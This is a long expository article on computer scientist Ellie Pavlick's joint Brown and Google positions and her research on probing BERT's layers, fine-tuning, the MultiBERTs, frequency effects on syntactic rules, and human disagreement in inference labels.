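# Ellie Pavlick's research at Google and Google DeepMind alongside her Brown University lab

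## Pavlick's two posts and the basic terms of the research

Ellie Pavlick is a computer scientist at Brown University, where she leads the Language Understanding and Representation (LUNAR) Lab. She works in natural language processing, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with human language, and is mainly interested in what happens inside the programs behind chatbots when they take in a text and produce a reply. She has also worked as a research scientist at Google, most recently in its AI division, Google DeepMind. She and Google colleagues wrote several studies of BERT, a text model that Google released in 2018, and a study of how far people disagree about what a sentence implies.

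Pavlick came to computing late. In 2012 she earned bachelor's degrees in economics from Johns Hopkins University and in saxophone performance from the Peabody Conservatory, according to her Brown faculty biography (Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign, *Ellie Pavlick*). She then took a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania, where she helped build a database of 100 million English phrases paired with paraphrases. By the time she finished in 2017, the field had made fast progress with neural networks, but she was not much impressed. "The models are shallow," she told Brown's computer science department in an interview about her appointment (Brown CS, 2017). She added that research should start from what nobody yet knows how to do.

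### The Brown post and the lab

That interview gave the summer of 2018 as her starting date, and The Brown Daily Herald's *New CS professor Pavlick seeks to unite tech, language* (2018) confirmed that October that she had joined in July. Brown CS's *Ellie Pavlick Receives A Distinguished Named Chair* (2024) instead gives 2017 as the year she arrived, which is probably a slip for the year Brown hired her. The same notice records her promotion on July 1, 2024, from Manning Assistant Professor to Briger Family Distinguished Associate Professor of Computer Science. She is also an associate professor of linguistics and of cognitive and psychological sciences.

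In 2025 she became the first director of ARIA, a national institute at Brown for research on trustworthy AI assistants. Its first application is mental health, and the US National Science Foundation supports it with a $20 million grant. Brown University (2025) named Google among the institute's additional collaborators, so the company is connected to her Brown work through the institute as well as through her own employment.

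Pavlick launched the LUNAR Lab when she arrived at Brown in 2018. As an example for the student newspaper, she contrasted "I'm going to Michigan" with "I'm going home". Both can describe the same trip, but a listener learns different things from them, and she wanted computers to register the difference. The lab's aims have since grown. On her Brown homepage, *Ellie Pavlick*, she says the lab wants to understand how language "works" and to build models that understand it as people do. She also includes more general abilities, such as reasoning, learning and representing concepts, and wants to compare how humans and models achieve them. The lab's partners at Brown include roboticists, cognitive scientists and neuroscientists.

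Philosophers and linguists have long asked whether a word like "purple" can mean anything to a speaker who has never seen a color. In Quanta Magazine's *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?*, Pavlick describes how her lab tested this question on a language model. The researchers gave the model a few color words with the numerical codes that computers use for them, then asked for the code of another color. Because the model might have memorized the codes from the web, they also shifted every color, pairing "yellow" with the code for green, for example. The model's answers still fit the shifted scheme. Pavlick takes this as evidence that the model has learned something about how colors relate to each other, and not only a list of codes.

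### The Google post

Pavlick worked at Google as an intern while she was a doctoral student. After her doctorate, she spent a year at Google Research in New York, as she told The Brown Daily Herald, before moving to Brown in Providence.

The date she began holding a Google post alongside the professorship is harder to establish. The newspaper's article of October 2018 refers to her time at the company as finished. Google Research's *Ellie Pavlick*, an undated staff profile, lists her as both an assistant professor at Brown and a member of Google AI in New York. The first firm date is May 2022, when the podcast Computing Up (2022) introduced her as a research scientist at Google AI. That same month, Potts and Alic (2022), in *Podcast episode*, interviewed her for a Stanford course, and she spoke of being "also at Google" while working as an academic. This post therefore began between July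 2018 and May 2022. Her papers with Google researchers from 2019 onward suggest a date early in that period, but this is a guess, since co-authors can work for different employers.

The changing names of her Google affiliation (Google Research, Google AI, Google DeepMind) probably reflect the company's reorganizations more than any change in her work. Google merged DeepMind with the Brain team of Google Research in April 2023, and a year later Quanta Magazine described her as working at Google DeepMind. Her title was research scientist in both 2022 and 2025.

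These profiles also don't say how many hours she works for Google, and neither she nor Google calls the post part-time in them. She could hardly work there full time, since she also teaches, runs a lab and directs a national institute.

Pavlick very likely held both posts at the end of 2025, but her status a year later is not established. *AI human understanding and values*, published in Brown Alumni Magazine in December 2025, describes her as working at Google DeepMind and directing ARIA at the same time. Her homepage also names Google DeepMind, but it lists her as an assistant professor, a rank she left in July 2024, so the text is old. *Ellie Pavlick*, from Colby College's Davis Institute for AI, is dated May 2026 but repeats the homepage almost word for word, including the outdated rank, so it adds no independent evidence.

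### The first papers with Google colleagues

The earliest paper on her Google profile, *Identifying 1950s American Jazz Musicians* (2017), came out of the internship. Pavlick and Marius Paşca, a Google researcher in California, tried to build a program that could find members of narrow categories, such as Charles Mingus for "1950s American jazz musicians". The usual method searched for phrases of the form "X such as Y", which fails when nobody has written the full category name next to the musician's. Pavlick and Paşca instead split the category name into its noun and modifiers. Their program used 30 million facts extracted from the web to identify the properties that connect a modifier to its noun. For example, an American composer is typically one born in America, while an American novel is one written there. To score a candidate on one modifier, the program multiplied the weight of each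 property by the strength of the evidence that the candidate had it, then added the results. A candidate needed some support for every modifier to be included in the category.

The method made some mistakes, such as interpreting "child actor" as an actor who has children. But when the two tested it on rebuilding Wikipedia's category pages, it beat a strong baseline built on the older method by more than 10 points on a standard measure of how well a system ranks right answers above wrong ones.

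The second paper, *WikiAtomicEdits* (Faruqui, Pavlick and colleagues, 2018), dates from her year in New York. It collects 43 million small changes to Wikipedia sentences in eight languages. About 26 million are insertions of a single unbroken phrase and 17 million are deletions. The idea is that an editor who adds a phrase to a complete sentence presumably thought the sentence lacked something, and the phrase shows what. Adjectives and adverbs made up nearly 30% of the single words editors inserted in English, three and a half times their share of Wikipedia text in general.

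The team also gave people a sentence and a phrase and asked where the phrase belonged. In English, individual annotators chose the original editor's position 66% of the time. The researchers then read 100 sentences on which annotators had disagreed. In 49, the different positions left the meaning intact, and in 22 they changed it significantly. Only 16 looked like plain mistakes by an annotator. Pavlick would later return to the point that disagreement between annotators is often not error.

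The corpus paper's four authors all listed Google AI Language, the company's language research team, as their affiliation. Two of them, Ian Tenney and Dipanjan Das, became Pavlick's co-authors on a much-discussed 2019 paper about the inner workings of BERT. Tom Kwiatkowski, her co-author on the 2019 study of human disagreement, was also a Google researcher and the first author of Natural Questions, a Google dataset for testing question-answering systems.

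### What is inside a language model

The sentence "She died in 1949 from an illness" from the Wikipedia paper is enough to explain the terms the later studies depend on.

A *language model* is a program that estimates which words are likely in a given context. For the blank in "The doctor treated the patient's ___", a good model gives a high probability to "illness" or "infection" and a very low one to "umbrella". The models behind chatbots predict the next word from the words before it, while BERT predicts missing words from the words on both sides. In both cases, the estimate depends on the model's *parameters*, a very large set of adjustable numbers (about 110 million in the smaller of BERT's two original versions).

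The program first turns each word into a list of numbers, 768 of them in that smaller BERT. It then passes these lists through twelve *layers*. Each layer recalculates every word's list, mixing in information from the other words. A word's list at a given layer is its *representation* there. Before the first layer, "died" has the same list in "She died in 1949" as in "The engine died", apart from a marker of its position. Some layers later, the two lists differ because one now includes information from "she" and the other from "engine".

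The parameters start out random, and *pretraining* gives them useful values. For BERT, Google's researchers hid some of the words in a large collection of books and Wikipedia articles and had the model guess them. After each batch of guesses, an automatic procedure adjusted the parameters slightly to make the right words more probable. Nobody had to label the text by hand, because the hidden words were the answers.

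*Fine-tuning* comes after pretraining and prepares the model for a particular job, usually with labeled examples. One such job is natural language inference, in which the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. "She died from an illness" follows from the example sentence, but not the other way around, because the shorter sentence doesn't give the year. Fine-tuning on many such pairs changes the parameters again, starting from their pretrained values rather than random ones.

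A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's parameters at one moment in one training run. When researchers report a finding about "BERT", they have usually examined one checkpoint. If Google had repeated the training with different random starting values, the model would have had different parameters and might have handled some sentences differently. The abstract of one of her papers on the Google Research profile distinguishes the artifact (the saved copy) from the procedure (the way of training that produced it), because a finding about the artifact may not hold for the procedure.

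Nobody can look at the 768 numbers in a representation and see whether "died" is a verb, so researchers train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to do it. They freeze the language model so that its parameters no longer change, run many sentences through it, and save the representations of the words at one layer. They then train the probe to predict each word's correct part of speech from its representation, and test it on words from sentences they kept out of the training. If the probe labels "died" and thousands of other words correctly, the layer carries information about parts of speech. Researchers can repeat this at each layer to see where in the model the information is easiest to find.

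But the presence of information does not show that the model uses it. Pavlick gave Potts and Alic the example of a model that represents a word as a noun but bases its prediction on the word's capital letter. A probe for nouns would still succeed. To rule this out, researchers need a *causal intervention*, in which they change part of the model's internal state and check whether the output changes as predicted. In the example sentence, they might erase the information that marks the gap after "an" as a place for a noun. If the model then predicts verbs, it was relying on that information. If it still predicts "illness", either it was relying on something else or the erasure was incomplete.

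Pavlick described a successful intervention of this kind to Quanta Magazine. Her group found a single list of numbers inside a language model that works as a general instruction to retrieve a capital city. Adding this list to the model's internal state makes it answer "Paris" when the question is about France and "Warsaw" when it is about Poland. The experiment is evidence that the model did not store each capital as an unrelated fact.

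## Inspecting trained models with probes

### The workshop and edge probing

The joint work on what happens inside language models began at a summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University in 2018. Samuel Bowman of New York University had proposed that the group look for a good way to turn a whole sentence into one list of numbers, as researchers already did for single words. Then ELMo came out, a model that gave a word different numbers in different sentences, and the group switched to building similar models. Pavlick and Ian Tenney evaluated them. In her interview with Potts and Alic, Pavlick gave Tenney much of the credit for the method. He suggested using the large amount of text that people had already labeled for grammar and meaning to test the models systematically for one property after another.

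Tenney, Xia and colleagues named the method edge probing in *What do you learn from context?* (2019). An edge probe receives one or two spans of a sentence and must label the span, or the relation between the two. For example, given "Disney" and "it" from the sentence "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", the probe must predict whether both refer to the same thing. Its only input is the representations of the words inside the spans, so any information it has about the rest of the sentence must come from the language model. The researchers also kept the probe small to limit what it could infer on its own.

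They used eight main tasks. The table compares a probe given BERT's representations of the words before any context is added with a probe with access to all the layers of the larger, 24-layer BERT. The scores are F1, a measure out of 100 that penalizes both missed labels and wrong ones.

| Task | Example of what the probe decides | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Is "brand" a noun? | 88.1 | 96.9 |
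| Constituents | Is "is a global brand" a verb phrase? | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | In "Atmosphere is always fun", is "atmosphere" the subject of "fun"? | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Named entities | Is "Disney" a person, a place or an organization? | 91.8 | 96.5 |
| Semantic roles | In "Mary pushed John", is John the pusher or the one pushed? | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference | Do "Disney" and "it" refer to the same thing? | 75.7 | 91.4 |
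| Proto-roles | In "Mary pushed John", was Mary aware of pushing? | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Relations | Does one thing in the sentence cause the other? | 56.2 | 82.4 |

Context helped on every task, but mostly with grammar. In ELMo, which the team studied most closely, context added 15 points on constituents and 14 on dependencies, but only 5 and 1 on two proto-role datasets. On semantic roles, it added 19 points for the core roles (who did what to whom), which depend heavily on grammar, but only 9 for roles such as purpose or cause.

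Relations are an apparent exception, with a gain of 22 points in ELMo, but a word like "caused" is often enough to identify the relation. A probe that had information only about which words the sentence contained achieved more than 70% of that gain.

The team also checked how much of this ELMo had learned in training. With random weights in place of the trained ones, the probe still did better than it did without context, but training accounted for over 70% of the full improvement. Much of the information the probe used was local. Letting the context-free probe see one neighboring word on each side closed 72% of the gap to ELMo, and two words on each side closed 79%. The rest came largely from words farther away, and mattered most for coreference and the other tasks about meaning.

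Google employed Tenney and Das, helped sponsor the workshop, and donated computing resources to the team. The paper lists Pavlick under both Google and Brown. BERT came out as the work was ending, and the researchers reran their experiments to include it.

### BERT and the classical pipeline

Tenney then suggested running the probes layer by layer. Pavlick recalled that the graphs had "really nice shape" and that when the team put the tasks in order, they looked just as a linguist would expect.

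Older language software worked as a pipeline of separate programs. One tagged parts of speech, the next analyzed the grammar, and later ones identified names, semantic roles and coreference, each using the output of those before it. BERT was not designed with such stages. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether similar ones had formed during pretraining. They froze the model, trained probes for the same eight tasks, and used two measures to locate each task among the layers.

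The first measure relies on *mixing weights*. Instead of reading one layer, the probe reads a blend of them all:

mixed representation = γ × (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s₂₄h₂₄)

Here h₀ is a word's representation before the first layer, h₁ its representation after that layer, and so on. The weights s are positive and add up to 1, and γ scales the whole blend. The probe learns these numbers during its own training, and a large weight means that it found that layer useful for the task. The *center of gravity* summarizes the weights as an average layer:

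center of gravity = 0×s₀ + 1×s₁ + 2×s₂ + … + 24×s₂₄

Suppose a small model has layers 0 to 3 and the probe gives them weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The center of gravity is 0 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.9, so the useful information lies around layer 2.

*Cumulative scoring* instead measures how much each additional layer helps. The researchers trained one probe on layer 0 alone, another on layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. The gain from a layer, Δ, is the score with that layer minus the score without it. The *expected layer* is the average of the layer numbers, weighted by these gains:

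expected layer = (1×Δ₁ + 2×Δ₂ + … + 24×Δ₂₄) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₂₄)

If the small model's scores are 60, 70, 85 and 90, the gains are 10, 15 and 5. The expected layer is (10 + 30 + 15) / 30, or about 1.83.

For the 24-layer BERT, the two measures came out as follows:

| Task | Expected layer | Center of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.4 | 11.7 |
| Constituents | 3.8 | 13.1 |
| Named entities | 4.6 | 13.2 |
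| Dependencies | 5.7 | 13.8 |
| Semantic roles | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| Relations | 9.4 | 12.8 |
| Coreference | 9.5 | 15.8 |
| Proto-roles | 9.9 | 12.7 |

The expected layers closely follow the order of the old pipeline, with parts of speech first, then grammar, semantic roles and coreference. Named entities come slightly early, ahead of dependencies. The expected layers are much lower than the centers of gravity because a probe can label many easy examples correctly from shallow clues in the first few layers. Harder examples need later layers, where the probes put most of their weight.

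The centers of gravity give a less clear order, with proto-roles second, mainly because the weights for proto-roles and relations are spread almost evenly over the network. Perfectly even weights on layers 0 to 24 would give a center of gravity of 12, so a value of 12.7 is weak evidence of where BERT handles proto-roles. Grammatical information was generally concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was more spread out. The researchers could not tell whether BERT represents meaning poorly or meaning is harder to locate in particular layers.

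They also followed single sentences through the smaller BERT. One, from a baseball report, begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". In the early layers, the probe for named entities labeled "toronto" as a place. After the probe for semantic roles labeled "toronto" as the thing that someone "smoked", the entity label changed to an organization, meaning the team. In another sentence, the probes first labeled "today" in "china today" as a date, and later labeled the two words together as the name of a broadcaster. The pipeline order holds on average, but in individual sentences information about meaning can come first and change a more basic label.

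Tenney, Das and Pavlick called the work exploratory and warned that other models might differ from BERT. They added that a pattern may exist even if a probe fails to find it, and that finding one does not show how the model uses it. Pavlick was blunter in 2022, when she told Potts and Alic that "it was not a hypothesis-driven study" and that the team had not decided in advance what would count as success. She worried that she had seen what she wanted to see, since there are several ways to define the layer at which a task "happens".

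### What fine-tuning changes

These studies examined BERT after pretraining alone, but most people fine-tuned it before using it. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi, Pavlick and Tenney (2020) investigated whether this further training erases what the probes had found. The paper lists Pavlick at both Google Research and Brown and gives a Google email address for her, so she very likely held her Google post by April 2020, two years before the podcasts that mentioned it when introducing her.

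The team fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT separately for three tasks: natural language inference, answering questions about Wikipedia passages, and dependency parsing (finding the grammatical links between the words of a sentence). They then ran the edge probes again and found that fine-tuning had left most of the linguistic information in place. After training on inference, scores fell by less than one point on seven of the eight probing tasks and by about two on constituents. The largest drop after fine-tuning on any of the three tasks was 2.9 points. A BERT with random parameters scored between 6 and 41 points below the original.

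Fine-tuning must have changed something, though, because the models could do new tasks. To find out which layers had changed, the researchers took 5,000 words in context and calculated how similar BERT's representations of each pair were, before and after fine-tuning. If the two sets of similarities correlate strongly at some layer, that layer still arranges the words in much the same way. They averaged the results over three separately pretrained models so that the findings would not depend on one checkpoint.

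Training on inference changed BERT the least. Even at the second-to-last layer, its correlation with the original model was 0.84. Training on question answering changed the model little through layer 7, while training on parsing changed it from layer 4 or 5 upward.

The team then tested whether these changes mattered for performance. They froze the lower layers during fine-tuning, and in another experiment removed the upper layers. For inference, accuracy dropped only when they froze the last two layers, and a model cut down to three layers did about as well as the full one, while question answering needed five layers. The researchers concluded that a model can solve most examples in their inference dataset with fairly shallow processing, even though inference in general is hard.

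Probes could already read dependencies from the original BERT with a score of about 95, which makes the result for parsing surprising at first. But probing is easier than parsing, because a probe receives two words already known to be linked and only has to name the link, while a parser also has to find which words are linked. Merchant and colleagues suggested that building the whole tree of links takes additional layers, but they left the question open.

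Fine-tuning also changed BERT much less on ordinary Wikipedia sentences than on text from the task it was learning. The team called fine-tuning a "conservative process" and thought it might generalize better if it used more of the model. Zhou and Srikumar reached a similar view with other probing techniques in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021). In their experiments, fine-tuning moved examples with different labels farther apart while largely preserving the original arrangement.

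Earlier studies had found that fine-tuned models often ignore grammar and rely on shortcuts, such as how many words two sentences share. The 2020 results make it unlikely that this happens because fine-tuning erases the grammar. The information is still there, but the model may not use it for its answer.

### Disputes over the pipeline

Critics have mostly accepted the 2019 measurements but disputed what they mean. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) reproduced the main result but suspected that part of it came from context length, the length of the span of words the model must process to make a given prediction. Some tasks connect words that are farther apart than others do, and BERT may need more layers to connect distant words whatever the task.

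They compared named entities with dependencies. Among examples of similar context length, dependencies always had the lower expected layer. But when they took only long dependencies and only short names, dependencies had the higher one. So one task can seem to happen later than another just because the relevant words in its test data span longer stretches. By varying the mix of lengths for each of seven tasks, they could produce 196 different orders of the tasks.

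That is a serious problem for any claim about the exact sequence, but it doesn't make the order arbitrary. Seven tasks can be ordered in 5,040 ways, and BERT's behavior still rules out 96% of them. In the one reordering that Slobodkin and colleagues spell out, constituents and dependencies still come first, and coreference and proto-roles last. The evidence still supports a rough tendency for grammar to become readable before meaning.

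Even this tendency may overstate the importance of layers. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) probed a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one. They found that part-of-speech information alone was spread across different parts of the network, and suggested combining layers instead of looking for the single best one. In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) found that which layers seemed to hold semantic roles depended partly on the linguistic theory behind the labels.

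In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) found no conclusive support for a pipeline-like separation of the layers. They detected stronger regularities with a probe that also accounted for word position and differences between training runs, and argued that layer depth may be the wrong way to explain BERT.

The 2019 paper already reports both the spread of the weights and the revised labels, which partly answers these objections. Pavlick also told Potts and Alic that she did not regard BERT as a strict pipeline. She said that a reader who has decided that a word is a noun uses that decision to interpret the sentence, and may revise it if the interpretation fails. She became more confident in the overall result as related findings came in. These points are a reasonable defense of a loose hierarchy, but they do not support the stronger idea that each layer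 has its own job.

Her main reservation was that the probes don't establish cause. A real pipeline would mean that BERT needs the part of speech to work out the semantic role. The probes show only that the part of speech becomes readable earlier, and both could improve together for some other reason. "We don't make an explicit causal claim," she said, though she would have liked to make one. Her lab has since turned to interventions that could support such a claim.

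*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) gives this reservation more weight. It reports that how well a probe can read syntax from a model does not explain how well the model does on targeted tests of grammar. If models relied directly on what probes detect, models with better probe results should also do better on the grammar tests.

### Tests on newer models

BERT is small by current standards, and the 2019 paper left open whether other models would behave the same way. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) tested 25 models with up to 8 billion parameters, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. They asked whether a probe could recover a word's dictionary form ("walk" from "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense, in six languages.

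Across the models, simple probes identified a word's dictionary form best in the early layers and less well in later ones. They identified inflection about equally well in every layer, with accuracy of 90% or more in most languages, so this basic grammatical property has no particular place in the sequence.

Li and Subramani also gave their probes a control task in which each word had an arbitrary label. The probes for dictionary forms did almost as well on these labels, so they succeeded largely by memorizing words. The probes for inflection did much worse on the control, which suggests that they had learned a general pattern.

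In October 2025 Li and Subramani revised the paper, retitled it *Echoes of BERT*, and added the eight tasks from 2019. Their probes again found parts of speech and dependencies in the early layers, named entities and semantic roles in the middle layers, and coreference and relations in the late layers. This order held for BERT and much newer models such as Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2. The result is the best evidence so far that the 2019 order was not peculiar to BERT, although these probes also detect correlations, not causes.

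*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (September 2026) examines models' representations without using probes. It describes a geometric structure in them that follows linguistic patterns from layer to layer. The structure appears in BERT and in newer families such as Gemma and Llama, and the researchers interpret it as reaffirming the "contested results" of earlier work. Because they trained no classifier to find it, the pattern cannot be something a probe learned. They have so far shown it only for English, and their detailed case studies, on three tasks, use only BERT.

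## Experiments on training and studies of human judgment

The probing studies all began with already trained models. A probe can find information in such a model, but can't show which part of the training put it there or whether a second training run would have had the same result. To find out, Pavlick and her Google colleagues trained models themselves, in some cases changing the training text. They also studied how far people agree on the human labels that researchers use to train and score models.

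### Retraining BERT 25 times

Suppose a researcher measures gender bias in one BERT checkpoint and gets a score of 0.35. She applies a method for reducing bias, and the score falls to 0.25. To reduce it further, she trains a new BERT using the method from the start, but gets 0.30. The method may work less well that way, or the new run might have turned out more biased regardless of the method. She can't tell which, because she doesn't know how much the score varies between training runs.

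In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), including Pavlick, Tenney and Das, used a case like this to explain why one checkpoint cannot support claims about a training procedure. They trained the 12-layer BERT 25 times, varying only the random starting parameters and the order of the training text. They released all 25 final models and 28 earlier checkpoints from each of five runs.

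On most standard tests, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 copies. It beat all of them at recognizing when two questions ask the same thing, and did worse than all of them at answering questions about Wikipedia passages. The team had changed some training settings, so chance may not fully explain these gaps.

They also proposed a statistical test, the Multi-Bootstrap, for results from several runs. It estimates the average score of all the models that a procedure could produce:

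estimated average = (score of run 1 + score of run 2 + … + score of run 25) / 25

This estimate is uncertain because the 25 runs and the test sentences are small samples of the possible runs and sentences. The Multi-Bootstrap therefore resamples both. It picks 25 runs at random from the original 25, allowing repeats, so one run may appear three times and another not at all. It picks test sentences in the same way and recalculates the average. After 1,000 rounds, the spread of these averages shows how much the result depends on the particular runs and sentences the researchers used.

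To judge a change to the model, the test uses the same draw for the versions with and without the change and records the difference between them. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the changed version does worse instead of better. If the two versions don't start from the same checkpoints, the test draws the runs for each version separately.

For a case study, the team built coreference systems, which match pronouns to people, on top of each BERT copy and tested them on sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score measured how closely the systems' treatment of male and female pronouns followed the actual shares of men and women in each occupation, with 0 meaning no relation. Accuracy was about 63% and hardly varied between copies, but the bias score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher could therefore have reported almost no bias or a great deal, depending on which copy they downloaded.

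Next they trained each copy for another 50,000 steps on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. Average bias fell from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001), and accuracy did not change significantly. They also trained 25 new models on the swapped text from scratch. These averaged 0.19, but the further drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). If the team had resampled only the runs and treated the 60 occupations as fixed, the p-value would have been 0.005, and they might have reported an improvement that their data didn't support.

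The swapped text came from *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020), a study by Webster, Wang and colleagues, including Pavlick and Tenney. The study had already shown that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how strongly they associate professions with one gender. General-purpose techniques reduced the association, though each had trade-offs. Webster and colleagues advised developers to test for such correlations and to be wary of seemingly harmless differences in configuration. Researchers have to compare several models to show that high accuracy doesn't depend on a strong association, because probing one model could show only that it encodes the association.

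### Later tests with more runs

The MultiBERTs are all one size and one kind of model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to Pythia, a family of open models that predict the next word. It added nine new training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, bringing the total to 50 runs with 154 checkpoints each.

Accuracy was mostly stable from run to run, except in two runs of the largest model, both of which had sudden spikes in training error. Individual answers were less stable, so two runs can have nearly the same accuracy but answer many of the questions differently. By the end of training, runs of the same model scored only about 0.5 for agreement with a reference run, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

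The team also probed the models for seven properties, including parts of speech, dependencies and coreference. The scores rose from about step 1,000, leveled off for most tasks around step 10,000 of 143,000, and followed a similar course in every run. Studies that probed a single BERT would therefore probably have found similar information in another run. The results don't confirm the pipeline order, because these measures combine all the layers.

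Gender bias again varied a lot between runs, but van der Wal and colleagues suspected that small or poor benchmarks caused this, rather than real differences between the models. The same doubt applies in part to the MultiBERTs case study, which used only 60 occupations. The training of the coreference systems is unlikely to explain the variation there, because Sellam and colleagues trained five systems on each copy and found that the pretraining run still accounted for much of it.

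The PolyPythias are small because of the cost of training. Another group had trained ten models with 7 billion parameters each, but had not released them when van der Wal and colleagues published their paper in March 2025. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check whether training runs of the much larger models behind current chatbots are equally consistent.

### Rules and word frequencies

In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021), Wei, Garrette and colleagues, with Pavlick as the senior member of the team, tried to determine why BERT usually chooses the verb form that agrees with the subject. BERT could be applying a general rule or relying on which words often occur together. English speakers can apply the rule to any singular noun, whatever it means. They know that "the gorp adds nothing" is grammatical and "the gorp add nothing" is not, even if they have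 never heard of a "gorp".

Unlike the pipeline study, this one began with explicit hypotheses:

- An ideal rule-learner would never make mistakes, however rare the words.
- A learner of specific items would store only which words occur together, and would fail on new combinations.
- A rule-learner with noisy observations would know the rule but sometimes misjudge whether a word is singular or plural, especially a rare one.

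The researchers trained BERT from scratch on Wikipedia alone so that they could count every word in its training data. They tested it by hiding the verb in a sentence and comparing the model's scores for the singular and plural forms. They used about 23,000 natural sentences and a set of 7.5 million grammatical but nonsensical ones, such as "The cities of chaperones play a long history." In the nonsensical sentences, the subject is the only clue to the right form, whereas natural sentences often contain others, such as "their".

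The table shows the percentage of errors by whether the subject and verb had appeared together in a training sentence. The two simple strategies represent a learner of specific items.

| | Natural, seen pair | Natural, new pair | Nonsense, seen pair | Nonsense, new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the more common verb form | 39.1 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Choose the more common subject–verb pair | 22.9 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
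| BERT | 3.3 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 17.6 |

BERT did only slightly worse on new pairs in the nonsense sentences, which is strong evidence against pure memorization. But its accuracy depended heavily on word frequency. It made errors in 2.2% of the nonsense sentences when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and in 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common. For example, "combat", which is also a noun, appears 102 times as often as "combats".

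These figures don't show which kind of frequency matters. A common word is usually also more common than its alternative, so the two effects are hard to separate in ordinary text. To separate them, Wei and colleagues chose 60 verbs, removed every sentence containing them, and put back a controlled number. In one experiment, they trained nine models on text containing each form of each verb 1, 3, 10, 30 and so on up to 10,000 times, respectively, always with equal numbers of singulars and plurals. Errors fell steadily as the verbs became more frequent.

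In another experiment, they held one form of each verb at 100 or 1,000 occurrences and varied the other from 1 to 10,000. Errors on the constant form rose as the other form became more common. Both kinds of frequency therefore affect BERT's choices. Probing a finished model could not have established this, because it would not show what the same model would have done with different training text.

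The team trained one model for each frequency, so a difference between any two models could be due to chance, a problem Sellam and colleagues had described three months earlier. A steady fall across nine models is much harder to explain by chance.

Wei and colleagues then used probes to find the source of the errors. One probe tested whether BERT represented the subject as singular or plural, and another did the same for the verb. For rare verbs, the second probe often failed, and the combined error of the two probes came close to BERT's actual error. This fits a model that has learned the agreement rule but not yet that "run" is a plural form. BERT needed between 10 and 100 examples of a verb to learn this, although in principle a sentence like "All of the dogs dax" is enough to show that "dax" is plural.

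But when one form of a verb was much more common than the other, BERT chose the common form even though the probe could still read the verb's number correctly. Wei and colleagues could not determine whether BERT's tendency to predict common words overrides a rule it does represent, or whether it has no rule in such cases. They concluded that the noisy rule-learner was the best of their three descriptions but doesn't account for this second effect. Intervening on BERT's internal state might show which explanation is right.

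Experiments like these need a new training run for every question about the data. In *Simfluence*, Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023) proposed simulating the runs instead to model the influence of individual training examples. Pavlick and Tenney were again coauthors. The simulator predicts how a model's performance would change if its training had included different examples. A probe cannot provide this information because it examines only the trained model. Researchers must still check the simulator's predictions against real runs.

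### How people disagree about what follows

Researchers usually build datasets for natural language inference by asking a few people whether one sentence follows from another and keeping the majority answer. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested the assumption behind this practice, that there is one right label and disagreement is noise.

The researchers took 100 sentence pairs from each of five existing datasets and showed each pair to 50 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site. The raters assumed that the first sentence was true and moved a slider to show how likely the second was, from definitely false (−50) to definitely true (50). After removing unreliable raters and pairs with too few usable answers, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They adjusted the scores for differences in how people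 used the slider.

Plank (2022), in *Is Human Label Variation Really so Bad for AI?*, gives one of these pairs: "Amanda carried the package from home" and "Amanda moved". The original dataset gives the pair a single label, that the second sentence follows from the first. This is correct if "moved" refers to physical motion, since nobody can carry a package from home without moving, but a reader who takes it to mean that Amanda changed her address has no reason to accept the label.

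If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair of sentences should form a single bell curve around the true answer, perhaps a wide one for a hard case. If people interpret the sentences in two ways, the ratings should have two peaks. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings for each pair and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. They then checked which model better predicted the ten ratings they had set aside. A second peak that came from a few careless raters would not improve the prediction.

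One curve was enough for most pairs, but for 20% of them the model had a second curve with more than a fifth of the total weight. The additional curves generally improved the predictions. Raters disagreed over whether "swatting" something must be forceful, whether a person who "confesses that" something happened must be telling the truth, and whether two descriptions referred to the same scene.

Giving people more context made them disagree more. The researchers were testing whether people disagree because they have too little context and imagine the missing details differently. They showed raters the same comparison as two single words, as two sentences, or as a full paragraph followed by a sentence. The average variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The published data, which Pavlick describes in *NLI-variation-data*, include about 100 such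 comparisons. In one comparison, most people agreed that "boating" may or may not involve "picnicking". When they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, many decided that it ruled picnicking out, while a smaller group still thought it possible.

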